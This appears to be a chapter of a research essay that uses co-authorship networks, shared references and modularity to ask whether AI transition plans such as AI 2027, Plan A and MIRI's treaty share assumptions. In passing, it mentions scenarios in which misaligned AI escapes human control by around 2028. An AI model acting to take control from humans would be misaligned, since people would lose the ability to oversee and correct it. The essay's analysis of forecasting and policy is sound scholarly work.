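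Their main result was homophily, the tendency of ties to join people who are already alike. Of all co-author links, 83.1% joined two people with the same label, compared with about half if links between two groups of these sizes were random. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% with other ethics authors.

The overall figure can exceed both groups' figures because a link between the groups lowers each group's share but counts only once in the total. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the network contains only safety and ethics authors. The 83.1% probably excludes links to mixed authors, who make up half the network, or counts each mixed author as either safety or ethics. Either method would make the two groups look more divided than they are.

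Roytburg and Miller checked their results against two null models, which are randomised versions of the network that show what chance would produce. One kept every link and shuffled the labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of links but randomly changed whom the links joined. They ran each model 1,000 times. Homophily in the real network was well above what either model produced, so the two communities do write mostly among themselves.

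The evidence that a few people bridge safety and ethics is weaker. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. But shuffling the safety and ethics labels only lowered the top 5%'s share to 86.4%, and changing the links lowered it to 77.0%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and has little to do with safety and ethics. Newman found something similar in physics, where on average 64% of the shortest chains to a scientist ran through just one of their collaborators.

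Roytburg and Miller also call the bridges fragile, and write that they decay much faster than in the null models when the best-connected authors are removed. Their figures for the top 5% don't support this. After they removed 200 authors, the share of chains through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with changed links.

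The safety and ethics communities are only slightly farther apart than chance would predict. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected no more often, at 15.0%. At seven links, the separation between the communities was no longer statistically significant.

The study establishes that safety researchers seldom write papers with ethics researchers. This matters for the nine plans because ethics researchers, who study AI's present harms, are among the people most likely to question premises that safety researchers take for granted. If few of them write with safety researchers, few will be able to object while a draft can still change.

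Roytburg and Miller's study cannot be used to count lineages among the plans. They excluded preprints, partly because many haven't passed peer review and partly to avoid counting papers twice. These are good reasons for a study of conference research, but transition plans usually come out as preprints, websites, forum posts and policy reports. A conference version of MIRI's treaty did appear, but in 2026, after the data end. Most of the plans' writers would also get the same safety label, so the study would not distinguish Aschenbrenner from MIRI. Counting lineages requires methods that find groups without labels chosen in advance, such as community detection.

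### Opponents who wrote an essay together

Kapoor and Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out. They argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They had been working on a project about AI's present and near-term effects. They disagreed with the *AI 2027* team so deeply that their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find.

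Kokotajlo publicly debated both men, and Lifland debated Kapoor. Scott Alexander recounted the debates in July 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and called the biggest dispute "paradigmatic". His side expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which its opponents' estimates of AI's limits would no longer apply.

Four months later the two camps published an essay together in Asterisk magazine. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft, which the others rewrote until it represented their views.

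All of them expected AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans do, but faster and more cheaply. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

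They still disagreed about the longer term. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory alone because it would require feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

The byline has five names and the note on authorship credits six people, so Newman's weight for each pair is 0.25 or 0.20. By this measure, Kapoor's tie to Kokotajlo is about as strong as Dean's tie to Kokotajlo from a single scenario. But Dean helped build the scenarios' premises, while Kapoor had published opposing ones before he and Kokotajlo first wrote together. This difference is visible in the dates of the earlier publications but not in a weight based on bylines.

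The agreement in this essay is better evidence than agreement between the AI Futures Project's two scenarios, because the two camps reached it from different premises. Carlini set out to find agreement when drafting the essay, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the essay grew out of a workshop where participants had looked for disagreement. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended the two-day CSET workshop in July 2025, and participants were surprised to find no strongly held disagreements about the near term.

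Some of the agreement was also recent. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028, so he could hardly have signed a statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. He and his colleagues attribute the change in his forecast to events and to improvements in their model. The two camps will still be less independent from now on. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they were continuing to work together on metrics to show which of their two futures is arriving. If both camps adopt those metrics, a flaw in the metrics would mislead both.

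## Finding groups from references and ties

Two teams that have never written together can still cite the same sources. Information scientists compare reference lists to sort documents into groups without choosing the groups in advance, and network researchers do the same with jobs, joint papers and other ties. Both methods work on transition plans, but with nine documents, one person's career can change the result.

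### Shared references

M. M. Kessler described bibliographic coupling in 1963. Two documents are coupled if they cite the same work, and the strength of the coupling is the number of works they both cite. In 1973 Henry Small described co-citation, which links two documents when a later document cites both.

Bibliographic coupling suits recent documents better than co-citation does, because a document's reference list is fixed when it is published. Co-citations accumulate over years, and they reflect what later readers thought belonged together more than what the authors had read. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) includes a typical co-citation map, in which the most central articles connect three main clusters and date from 1995, 2004 and 2015. Among the nine plans, MIRI's treaty cites both *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, so that pair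 has at least one co-citation. Plan A and Amodei's essay appeared in July and September 2026, so few documents can have cited both yet.

MIRI's treaty and *Superintelligence Strategy* have formal reference lists, so they can illustrate coupling. The treaty, by Scher and colleagues, lists 87 references, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists 52. Six works are on both lists, so the coupling strength is 6. Long lists share more works by chance, so researchers often divide the coupling strength by the square root of the product of the two lengths. The result here is 6/√(87 × 52), or about 0.09, on a scale where identical lists score 1.

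That is a weak link, but the six works come from a narrow circle. Two are RAND reports, one on AGI and national security and one on controls built into AI chips. The other four come from people or organisations behind the nine plans:

- Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction
- a 2024 MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart on verifying AI agreements
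- a 2024 Hoover Institution report whose four authors include Eric Schmidt and RAND's Jason Matheny

The deterrence plan cites the treaty's lead author, and the treaty cites the deterrence plan itself, so each team knew the other's work.

Two papers may cite the same source because both disagree with it. Scher and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner as an example of racing ahead while slowing rivals, an approach they reject. Hendrycks and colleagues cite him for "aggressive calls to seize strategic monopoly", which they contrast with their own proposal. Coupling gives this shared reference the same weight as if both teams had taken a number from his essays. The shared references to the RAND report on chip controls and the MIRI report on verification matter more, because both plans depend on governments being able to track chips.

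Finding the six matches takes some care. The two lists give different web addresses for the extinction statement, so a program that compared addresses would miss it. Hendrycks and colleagues name only the first author of the Hoover report, so their citation doesn't show that Schmidt was citing his own work. The treaty's appendix also has footnotes outside the numbered list, so there could be more than six shared sources.

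Most of the other plans are harder to compare in this way. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the AI Futures Project published on websites, where writers mostly link to their sources in the text. The large citation databases cover journals and conference proceedings and generally omit such pages. They also omit posts on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where much of the argument about superintelligence takes place. Even MIRI's formal reference list includes three forum posts. Coupling all nine plans would require collecting the links by hand and deciding whether a link to a news story counts as much as a reference to a technical report.

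Published maps of AI safety research don't fill this gap. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant rise in research activity since 2015, but also "a severe lack of research into concrete policies". Their survey came out four years before the oldest of the nine plans. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) has a newer map, which links terms that occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed papers. The largest of its four clusters covers the motivations and concerns behind the research, including trust and accountability. The others cover the safe control of agents in uncertain environments, methods such as neural networks, and cybersecurity. These clusters group topics, which rival plans can share. A treaty to halt AI and a plan to win the race both discuss chips, security and China, so a map of terms could easily put them in the same cluster.

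### From records to a network of plans

For the nine plans, ties between people are easier to collect than references. Turning these ties into groups takes five steps: setting the boundary of the network, recording who belongs to what, converting that record into ties between plans, weighting the ties, and searching for groups.

Which ties appear depends on where the boundary is drawn. At the end of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues thank 20 people, in acknowledgments that the table of contents leaves out. None of the 20 is on MIRI's or Aschenbrenner's list of thanks. But one of them, Corin Katzke, who contributed to the draft, also co-wrote the 2025 Oxford report on verification with Scher and 25 others. Katzke would connect *Superintelligence Strategy* to MIRI's treaty if the boundary included everyone thanked in a plan, but not if it included only authors.

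The example below covers six plans and uses only their authors' employers. It leaves out the two laboratory documents because their authorship is too uncertain, and the Gladstone plan because its authors share no known employer with the other authors.

The next step is to build a two-mode network, which links people to things, here authors to employers, and not directly to each other. Kokotajlo is linked to OpenAI and the AI Futures Project, Larsen to MIRI and the AI Futures Project, and so on. Each plan is then linked to the employers of everyone who signed it. *AI 2027* gets OpenAI, MIRI and the AI Futures Project, while *Situational Awareness* gets only OpenAI.

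Projection turns the table of plans and employers into a network of plans by counting the employers that each pair of plans shares. The counts come from multiplying the table by its transpose, which is the same table with rows and columns swapped. *AI 2027* shares three employers with Plan A and one with *Situational Awareness*.

| | *AI 2027* | Plan A | MIRI treaty | *Situational Awareness* | Amodei's essay | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Total |
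|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | – | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Plan A | 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| MIRI treaty | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *Situational Awareness* | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Amodei's essay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 4 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

Projection loses information about which ties share a source. Four of these plans have authors who worked at OpenAI, and that one shared employer becomes six ties in the table, one for each pair of plans. The three ties between *AI 2027* and Plan A all come from the same four people, who signed both, even though the ties look like separate connections.

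Weights can correct some of this if they suit the type of tie. Newman's weights for joint papers would give each pair of plans 1/(n − 1) for an employer that connects n plans. OpenAI connects four, so each of its ties would count 1/3. Google connects only two, Amodei's essay and *Superintelligence Strategy*, so its single tie would count 1, as much as the AI Futures Project's. That is plainly wrong, because the AI Futures Project is a handful of colleagues and Google is a huge company. A sensible weight for employers would depend on the organisation's size and whether the authors worked there at the same time. The calculation below starts with unweighted counts because they are easy to check.

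### Modularity

Community detection is the name for methods that divide a network into groups with more ties inside than chance would give. Many of them try to maximise modularity, a score that Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. For a given division of the network, it is

Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups. The number of ties in the whole network is m, and L is the number inside a group. To get d, add up the totals of the group's members, which counts each inside tie twice because it has two ends.

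L/m is the share of all ties that fall inside the group, and (d/2m)² is the share expected if ties were placed at random while each plan kept its number of ties. A group raises Q when the first share is larger than the second. Putting the whole network in one group always gives a Q of 0.

The six plans have 11 ties. Suppose *AI 2027*, Plan A and the MIRI treaty form one group. The group has 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 internal ties, and its members' tie totals add up to 14, so it contributes 5/11 − (14/22)², or about 0.05. The other three plans have 2 ties among themselves, and their tie totals add up to 8, so they contribute 2/11 − (8/22)², also about 0.05. Q is therefore about 0.10.

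None of the 203 ways to divide the six plans into groups scores higher than this one. The second-best division moves *Situational Awareness* into the group with *AI 2027*, Plan A and the treaty, and scores 0.08.

The winning division is historically questionable. It separates Aschenbrenner from Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI when he did, and groups him with Amodei, who had left years earlier. *Situational Awareness* has one tie to Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* and one to Amodei's essay. Because *AI 2027* has more ties overall, the number expected by chance is higher for it, at 6 × 3/22, or 0.82, compared with 0.55 for Amodei's essay. The tie to Amodei's essay therefore counts for more in the formula, although anyone who knew the dates would give it less weight.

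### Null models and missing people

The real network's modularity of 0.10 means little by itself, because an algorithm that searches for the best division will usually find one that scores above zero. For example, six plans tied in a simple chain, each to the next, have no real groups, but cutting the chain in the middle gives a modularity of 0.30.

Researchers deal with this by comparing the real network with null models. For the plans, they would shuffle which employers go with which plans, keeping the number of employers for each plan and the number of plans for each employer fixed, and find the best modularity each time. They would do this a thousand times to see how often chance produces a modularity as high as the real network's. The comparison can show that an impressive number is less unusual than it looks, as it did with the few authors who seemed to bridge safety and ethics in Roytburg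 and Miller's network.

In small networks, adding or dropping one tie can also change which division into groups scores highest. Nine plans can be divided in 21,147 ways but form only 36 pairs, many with no known tie, so several divisions will score almost the same. Removing people and employers from the six-plan network shows how easily the highest-scoring division changes.

| Change to the network | Best division | Q |
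|---|---|---|
| None | *AI 2027*, Plan A, MIRI treaty / *Situational Awareness*, Amodei's essay, *Superintelligence Strategy* | 0.10 |
| Drop jobs known not to overlap | *AI 2027*, Plan A, MIRI treaty, *Situational Awareness* / Amodei's essay, *Superintelligence Strategy* | 0.22 |
| Remove Google | *AI 2027*, Plan A, MIRI treaty / *Situational Awareness*, Amodei's essay / *Superintelligence Strategy* | 0.02 |
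| Remove OpenAI | *AI 2027*, Plan A, MIRI treaty / Amodei's essay, *Superintelligence Strategy* / *Situational Awareness* | 0.32 |
| Remove Kokotajlo | *AI 2027*, Plan A, MIRI treaty / *Situational Awareness*, Amodei's essay, *Superintelligence Strategy* | 0.44 |
| Remove Larsen | *AI 2027*, Plan A, *Situational Awareness* / Amodei's essay, *Superintelligence Strategy* / MIRI treaty | 0.05 |

Without Larsen, the MIRI treaty shares no employer with any other plan, and *Situational Awareness* joins the two AI Futures Project scenarios. Whether *AI 2027* is grouped with *Situational Awareness*, the best-known case for racing, or with the MIRI draft treaty for a halt therefore depends on Larsen's old job, whose dates are missing.

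Removing Kokotajlo leaves the groups unchanged but raises the score to 0.44, because he supplied every tie between them. Roytburg and Miller saw the same effect on a large scale, when removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of links within one camp by 6.6 percentage points. A higher score doesn't make the groups more real, though. The group around Amodei depends on his ties to Aschenbrenner, whom he never overlapped with at OpenAI, and Schmidt, whom he may never have met at Google.

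*AI 2027* and Plan A are in the same group in every row of the table, and the MIRI treaty joins them in all but one. These groupings are probably sound, but four shared authors and an acknowledgements list already showed them without any calculation. The other groupings depend on which ties are counted.

### The Wegman report

In 2006 three statisticians used a co-authorship network to argue that findings across the field of past temperature reconstruction might not be independent. Researchers in this field estimate past temperatures from natural records, known as proxies, such as tree rings, ice cores and corals. In 1998 and 1999 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published reconstructions going back as far as 1,000 years. Their graph, flat for centuries and then rising steeply, became known as the hockey stick, and other groups later published similar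 results.

Republican leaders of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce wanted an outside review of criticisms of this work. In *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction*, Wegman, Scott and Said supported the critics' main statistical objection, that Mann and his co-authors had centred their data incorrectly. They then asked how reliable peer review was in the field. Journal editors often look for referees in a paper's reference list. Wegman and his colleagues reasoned that if a field is small and its members write together, editors will tend to find sympathetic referees, and errors can spread.

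They built two networks from abstracts in an engineering database. One contained Mann and his co-authors, 43 people in all. They divided the 43 into nine blocks using a measure they called allegiance, which is higher for groups with many ties inside and few outside. Mann was in a block of his own because he had written with all the others. They also pointed to a clique, a group in which everyone is tied to everyone else, made up of Mann and six colleagues. The other network contained the 75 most frequently published authors in the field and split into 18 blocks. The report's summary concluded that supposedly independent studies "may not be as independent as they might appear".

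In *Adventures in social network analysis*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2006), pointed out that the network of 43 was circular, because anyone is central in a network of their own co-authors. He also traced the clique to a single 2003 article, whose 13 authors included all seven members of the clique. An article with 13 authors links all 78 pairs of them, so this one could have produced the entire clique without any other collaboration.

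Quiggin thought the network of 75 was a much more reasonable choice, but it supported the opposite conclusion, since some leading groups were close to Mann and others were not. Wegman and colleagues noted that Simon Tett, a fairly central author, had no direct tie to Mann, and that one group of five was isolated from everyone else. A reader who defended them in the comments replied that they had openly described the smaller network as centred on Mann and hadn't presented his position in it as a discovery. That is fair, but the report's summary still gave the number of Mann's co-authors as evidence about the field.

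They also had no baseline. Judging whether 75 climate scientists write together unusually often requires a similar network from another field or a null model. When the commenter asked for a comparison, Quiggin could offer only an informal one with his own subfield, and he attributed any difference to the larger research groups in climate science.

The analysis included the climate scientists who ran the blog RealClimate. In their post *The missing piece at the Wegman hearing* (2006), they joked about being called a tight-knit network, then complained that the hearing had not addressed the direct implication of the statistical criticism. The complaint is a good one, because it takes data and methods, not a map of co-authors, to determine whether an error in one study changes its result or the results of other studies.

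In 2008 Said, Wegman and others published part of the network analysis in the journal *Computational Statistics & Data Analysis*. The journal accepted the paper six days after receiving it, according to LSE. Kathleen Carley, an expert on network analysis, called the paper "more of an opinion piece" and said it had no data to support its claim that one style of co-authorship leads to abuse of peer review.

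Bradley complained in 2010 that parts of the report and the paper came from his textbook and other sources, including Wikipedia. The journal retracted the paper for plagiarism in *Retraction notice to "Social networks of author-coauthor relationships"* (2011). Retraction Watch reported in *Climate science critic Wegman reprimanded by one university committee* that one committee at Wegman's university reprimanded him for plagiarism and another found no misconduct.

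The network analysis fails for the reasons Quiggin and Carley gave, not because of the plagiarism, since copied text can be accurate. Co-authors have had the chance to influence each other, but they can still use different data and check each other's work, so dense co-authorship alone doesn't prove that their results depend on each other.

The same report contains better evidence, a table of the proxies used in twelve major reconstructions. Many of the proxies recur in most of the papers, so a faulty series of tree rings could mislead several teams, including teams that had never met. The table shows only that the results could share an error. Testing whether they do requires removing the shared proxy and repeating the calculation.

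The corresponding test for transition plans is to remove an estimate or source that several plans use and see which recommendations still follow. *AI 2027* and MIRI's treaty use the same timelines forecast. Without it, *AI 2027* would lose much of its timetable, but the case for the treaty would largely hold.

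## Whether linked authors think alike

Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team both picked 2027 as a plausible year for AI that can do the work of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, who led that team, had worked at OpenAI at the same time. One may have persuaded the other, in which case a single mistake could account for both dates. OpenAI may have hired both because they already expected fast progress. Or both may have extended the same trends in computing power, and would have picked 2027 even if they had never met.

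These explanations are influence, selection and common evidence. A tie between two authors is compatible with all three.

### Why ties alone can't separate the explanations

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) imagine a parent asking a boy called Ian whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him or has infected him with a parasite that suppresses fear. They might have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, because they met at a thrill-seekers' club, or because a shared hidden taste for thrills draws them both to roller coasters. Or they might both be on a collapsing bridge. Holding Joey back would tend to stop Ian only if Joey's example or the parasite is the cause.

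Some hidden traits affect both whom people befriend and how they behave. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends, and friends tend to share such a trait. Joey's past behaviour is then a clue to Ian's trait, so it helps predict what Ian will do next even if Joey has no influence on him. Shalizi and Thomas's main result is a proof that, without strong assumptions, no record of ties and behaviour is enough to distinguish this from real influence, however many people it covers.

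They also tested a popular way around the problem, which researchers had used to argue that obesity spreads between friends. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mostly from Joey to Ian, while a shared trait should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence on each other. The one-way pattern still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs. Acknowledgments are one-way ties too, so they don't by themselves show that ideas flowed from the person thanked to the author.

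Ogburn (2017) adds in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* that linked people often share an environment. In her example, two students move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery shop and the gym, and both gain weight. She notes that people who work together also tend to pay attention to the same information. Staff at an AI laboratory may see experimental results months before anyone else. Two colleagues could then reach the same forecast without discussing it, but they would share an error if the results were misleading.

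Ogburn shows why checking what people thought before they met can fail to reveal whether one influenced the other. Two injured runners become friends, and both slowly gain weight because they have stopped exercising. They looked alike when they met and changed in the same way afterwards, but neither influenced the other. Similarly, two researchers who tend to think alike might both have expected AGI in 2050, then both have moved their forecasts to 2030 after seeing the same new model.

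Data from a single moment make the problem worse. *Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation* (2024) notes that the model researchers normally use on such data ignores hidden similarity. Most of the plans' authors appear in the sample only once, so it can't show how anyone's views changed. Shalizi and Thomas say influence can be identified if researchers observe the traits that affect either the behaviour or the ties. For writers of transition plans, the closest substitute for observing those traits is reading what they published before they joined an employer.

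### What Kokotajlo had written before OpenAI

Kokotajlo's August 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, predates his job at OpenAI. He wrote it for a workshop on "vignettes", short fictional histories of the future. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. The *AI 2027* team later used much the same method, which therefore did not come from his time at OpenAI.

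The premises are harder to date. *What 2026 looks like* ends before the period when machines take over AI research in *AI 2027*. The post also commends the "tales of doom" by Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. Ideas from OpenAI's staff could have reached Kokotajlo through public writing before he worked there.

Some premises of *AI 2027* probably came from work at OpenAI. Its authors' summary, which Manuel copied when sharing the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed it. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, over a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo was probably still working at OpenAI then.

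The early draft also shows that the *AI 2027* team can't have taken its date from the published essays in *Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner released in June 2024. When the work began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after that year. Lifland recalled Kokotajlo reasoning that AI was already very good at most things except tasks with many steps, and mainly needed training on those. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo could still have influenced each other in person at OpenAI, but no dated record shows whether they did.

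Lifland's account also shows how one person's estimate became a team's. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time *AI 2027* came out, but changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story, so the team left it alone. The detailed timeline forecasts came late in the project and mostly explained the authors' reasoning. Everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, so the date wasn't imposed on them, but it doesn't represent five separate estimates.

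### Assumptions that may have come from OpenAI

The critic who argued on LessWrong that Kokotajlo could leave OpenAI and still hold its assumptions gave examples from *AI 2027*. One American company that resembles OpenAI pulls far ahead of the others. In the ending where humanity survives, the government shuts down the projects of that company's American competitors and sells the company most of their computing power, which the critic considered an excellent outcome for OpenAI. China's AI is always misaligned while America's may be safe, so making AI safe and beating China become the same goal. The critic also blamed OpenAI for the forecast's heavy emphasis on computing power.

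A defender of the forecast replied that the story would work equally well with a different company in the lead, and that the nationality of the first superintelligence matters less than whether it is aligned, since a Chinese monopolist would probably build the same misaligned system. The authors had also written about the danger of someone using AI to seize power. The critic partly accepted the first point, but thought a company like Google would be more likely to keep its best model for itself.

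The complaint about computing power is the weakest. Gladstone's plan has no authors with known ties to OpenAI, but it also centres on computing power, probably because larger training runs have produced better models.

The assumption that a single company dominates is more likely to have been inherited. MIRI's post on the forecast includes the same objection from one of its own researchers, who called it "very wrong" to treat one company as three or more months ahead. The researcher wrote that OpenAI had once been the clear leader but no longer was. Kokotajlo worked there during part of that period, so he could have absorbed the assumption from the company or simply observed that it was true at the time. The *AI 2027* team also argued that the leader's advantage would compound once its own AI was speeding up its research.

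### Disagreement among people who worked together

The MIRI researcher's post is a good test of whether colleagues think alike, since other MIRI staff had helped with *AI 2027*. The researcher disagreed with much of the story, expecting fiercer competition, worse security and a stronger China, which might even be in the lead by August 2027. The researcher also expected rival laboratories to stay close to one another in progress because employees change jobs, talk at parties and publish results.

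But the researcher's best guess matched the forecast's central claim that there was a strong chance nearly everyone would be dead within six years. The researcher thought humans would most probably lose control in 2028, a few months later than in the forecast, and expected AI research to speed up slightly less. The researcher disagreed about how the race would unfold but accepted almost all the premises behind it.

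Reactions to Plan A show a similar pattern. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a sympathetic blogger's collection of responses, MIRI's president Nate Soares says he and the AI Futures Project "agree on quite a lot". He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work. He expects that people who use AI to help with alignment will settle on wrong answers, and he would prefer a full shutdown. Richard Ngo helped improve Plan A before publication, then criticised it publicly. He wanted a slower transfer of control to AI and challenged the idea of a race with China.

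The Lightcone employee who had spent months on Plan A preferred either of two alternatives to it, according to comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One is a shutdown that lasts more than 25 years. The other keeps much of Plan A but restricts the supply of chips, instead of building vast datacentres and trying to hold back new algorithms. The employee thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Both alternatives respond to the same fear as Plan A, that superintelligence will arrive before anyone can control it.

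Tom Davidson, who wrote about the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, accepts in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that AI research could run out of control, but argues that Plan A may make this worse. Under the plan, governments agree to hold back software while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapses, AI could improve far faster than it would have without the deal.

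People further from the project were more likely to reject its premises. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and people like him who don't. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Krier, who worked for the British government in 2018, said the plan resembled what he had heard from the AI safety community for nearly a decade, but was more detailed. His memory is evidence that some of Plan A's ideas are older than the AI Futures Project, though it doesn't show who first had them.

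These are a few prominent reactions, so they can't show how often linked people agree. But they fit the idea that colleagues argue about remedies while outsiders argue about whether there is a problem.

Policies can also spread between teams with weak ties. Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which the blogger describes as a version of the deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks complained in a comment on Plan A's release that its authors hadn't cited his paper on this point, although he had told them about it beforehand. He shares no known employer with them. A direct conversation like this is better evidence of contact than an employment tie, but it doesn't show that they got the idea from him.

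### Four premises compared

If writers pick up premises through their ties to one another, plans with closer ties should agree more about the facts. The table compares four of the plans on timing, automated AI research, alignment and the rivalry between the United States and China. *AI 2027*, Plan A and the MIRI treaty are closely tied through shared authors, former staff and reviewers. *Situational Awareness* is tied to *AI 2027* and Plan A mainly through OpenAI, and has no documented tie to the MIRI treaty.

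| Plan | Timing | Automated AI research | Alignment | US-China rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence in 2027, close to the team's likeliest year | Takes AI from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year | Fails in the ending the team thought likelier | Pushes the leading company to keep racing |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Superintelligence in 2030 without a deal | The point at which governments must step in | Probably solvable, but not in a few months | Manageable through a verified deal |
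| *An International Agreement* | Median forecasts of 2028 to 2033 for automated AI research | Could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years | Unsolved, and may take decades | Manageable through a treaty |
| *Situational Awareness* | Automated researchers plausible by 2027, superintelligence by 2030 | Fits a decade of progress into a year or less | Solvable with great care, using each AI to help align the next | America must win |

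All four agree, at least roughly, on the first two premises. They hardly differ on timing, so ties can't explain differences in timing within this group. Aschenbrenner and MIRI's drafters agree about automated research as much as people who worked together do. Hendrycks and his co-authors have few ties to any of them, but also treat a rival's automated research as serious enough to justify sabotage.

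Some of this agreement comes from the choice of sample. People who expect superintelligence in fifty years have little reason to write an urgent plan for its arrival. Including Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect gradual change over decades, would make timing look much more disputed.

The plans' positions on alignment and China correspond more closely to the ties between their writers. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A's position on alignment as "probably solvable — but not in three months", and probably not in time. Lifland said the *AI 2027* team had tried to write a happy ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make its politics realistic. MIRI's drafters are even more pessimistic, and all three groups think a race leaves too little time to solve alignment.

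Aschenbrenner is more hopeful. According to the newsletter AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* of *Situational Awareness*, he expects laboratories to recognise the danger during an intelligence explosion and move most of their resources to alignment. He wants them to treat the decision to build each new generation of AI as seriously as a military operation. He credits the people he calls doomers with foresight but thinks their view of the danger is out of date. He also thinks a pause would be too risky for the free world, while Plan A and MIRI's draft say China could agree to one.

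Linked authors also tend to agree on policy, if the categories are broad enough. Plan A and the MIRI treaty both propose a deal with China, while Aschenbrenner wants to stay ahead of it. With finer categories, the linked plans differ. The MIRI treaty would ban research that Plan A would publish, and it would allow as long as alignment takes, whereas Plan A aims for 2040. In this small group, close ties predict views on alignment and China somewhat better than they predict detailed policy, and they don't predict views on timing at all.

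The difference between linked and unlinked plans comes entirely from Aschenbrenner's opinions, because he is the only author in the table outside the closely tied group. He and Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in the same month, also show that colleagues can share a forecast and draw opposite conclusions from it.

### Testing for shared errors

Agreement does harm only where the shared premise is wrong, and readers can check a premise when it leads to forecasts with dates. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. He also expected it to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year.

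AGI Friday's author organised a reading group that went through these predictions a year later, and he published his assessment in autumn 2025. He judged the first one right for homework and exams, and cited AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress had also come in a somewhat different form, since OpenAI's larger base model, GPT-4.5, had disappointed him while models trained to reason step by step had improved greatly. Aschenbrenner had expected both larger models and better ways of using them, so this was at most a partial miss. The largest gap was in agents that carry out tasks online, which still failed most of the time.

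*AI 2027* was slightly too optimistic about agents in the same period. It forecast that by mid-2025 they would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. The forecast's defender on LessWrong reported actual scores of 60% on OSWorld in early August and 75% on SWE-bench Verified in June. In his introduction to Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that *AI 2027* had correctly predicted the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. He helped write both scenarios, so his assessment is generous, but the 2025 forecasts were still only a few months early.

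Both teams may have expected useful agents a little too early, and for a similar reason. They believed that existing models mainly needed training and tools to work on longer tasks. A shared premise would produce this sort of error.

However, people with no tie to either team also expected AGI around 2027. MIRI's researcher noted that when *AI 2027* came out, the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold both had late 2027 as roughly the most likely time for AGI and 2031 as the median. If 2027 proves too early, many of these people will have made the same mistake. They may have read the same writers, so their agreement may not be fully independent either.

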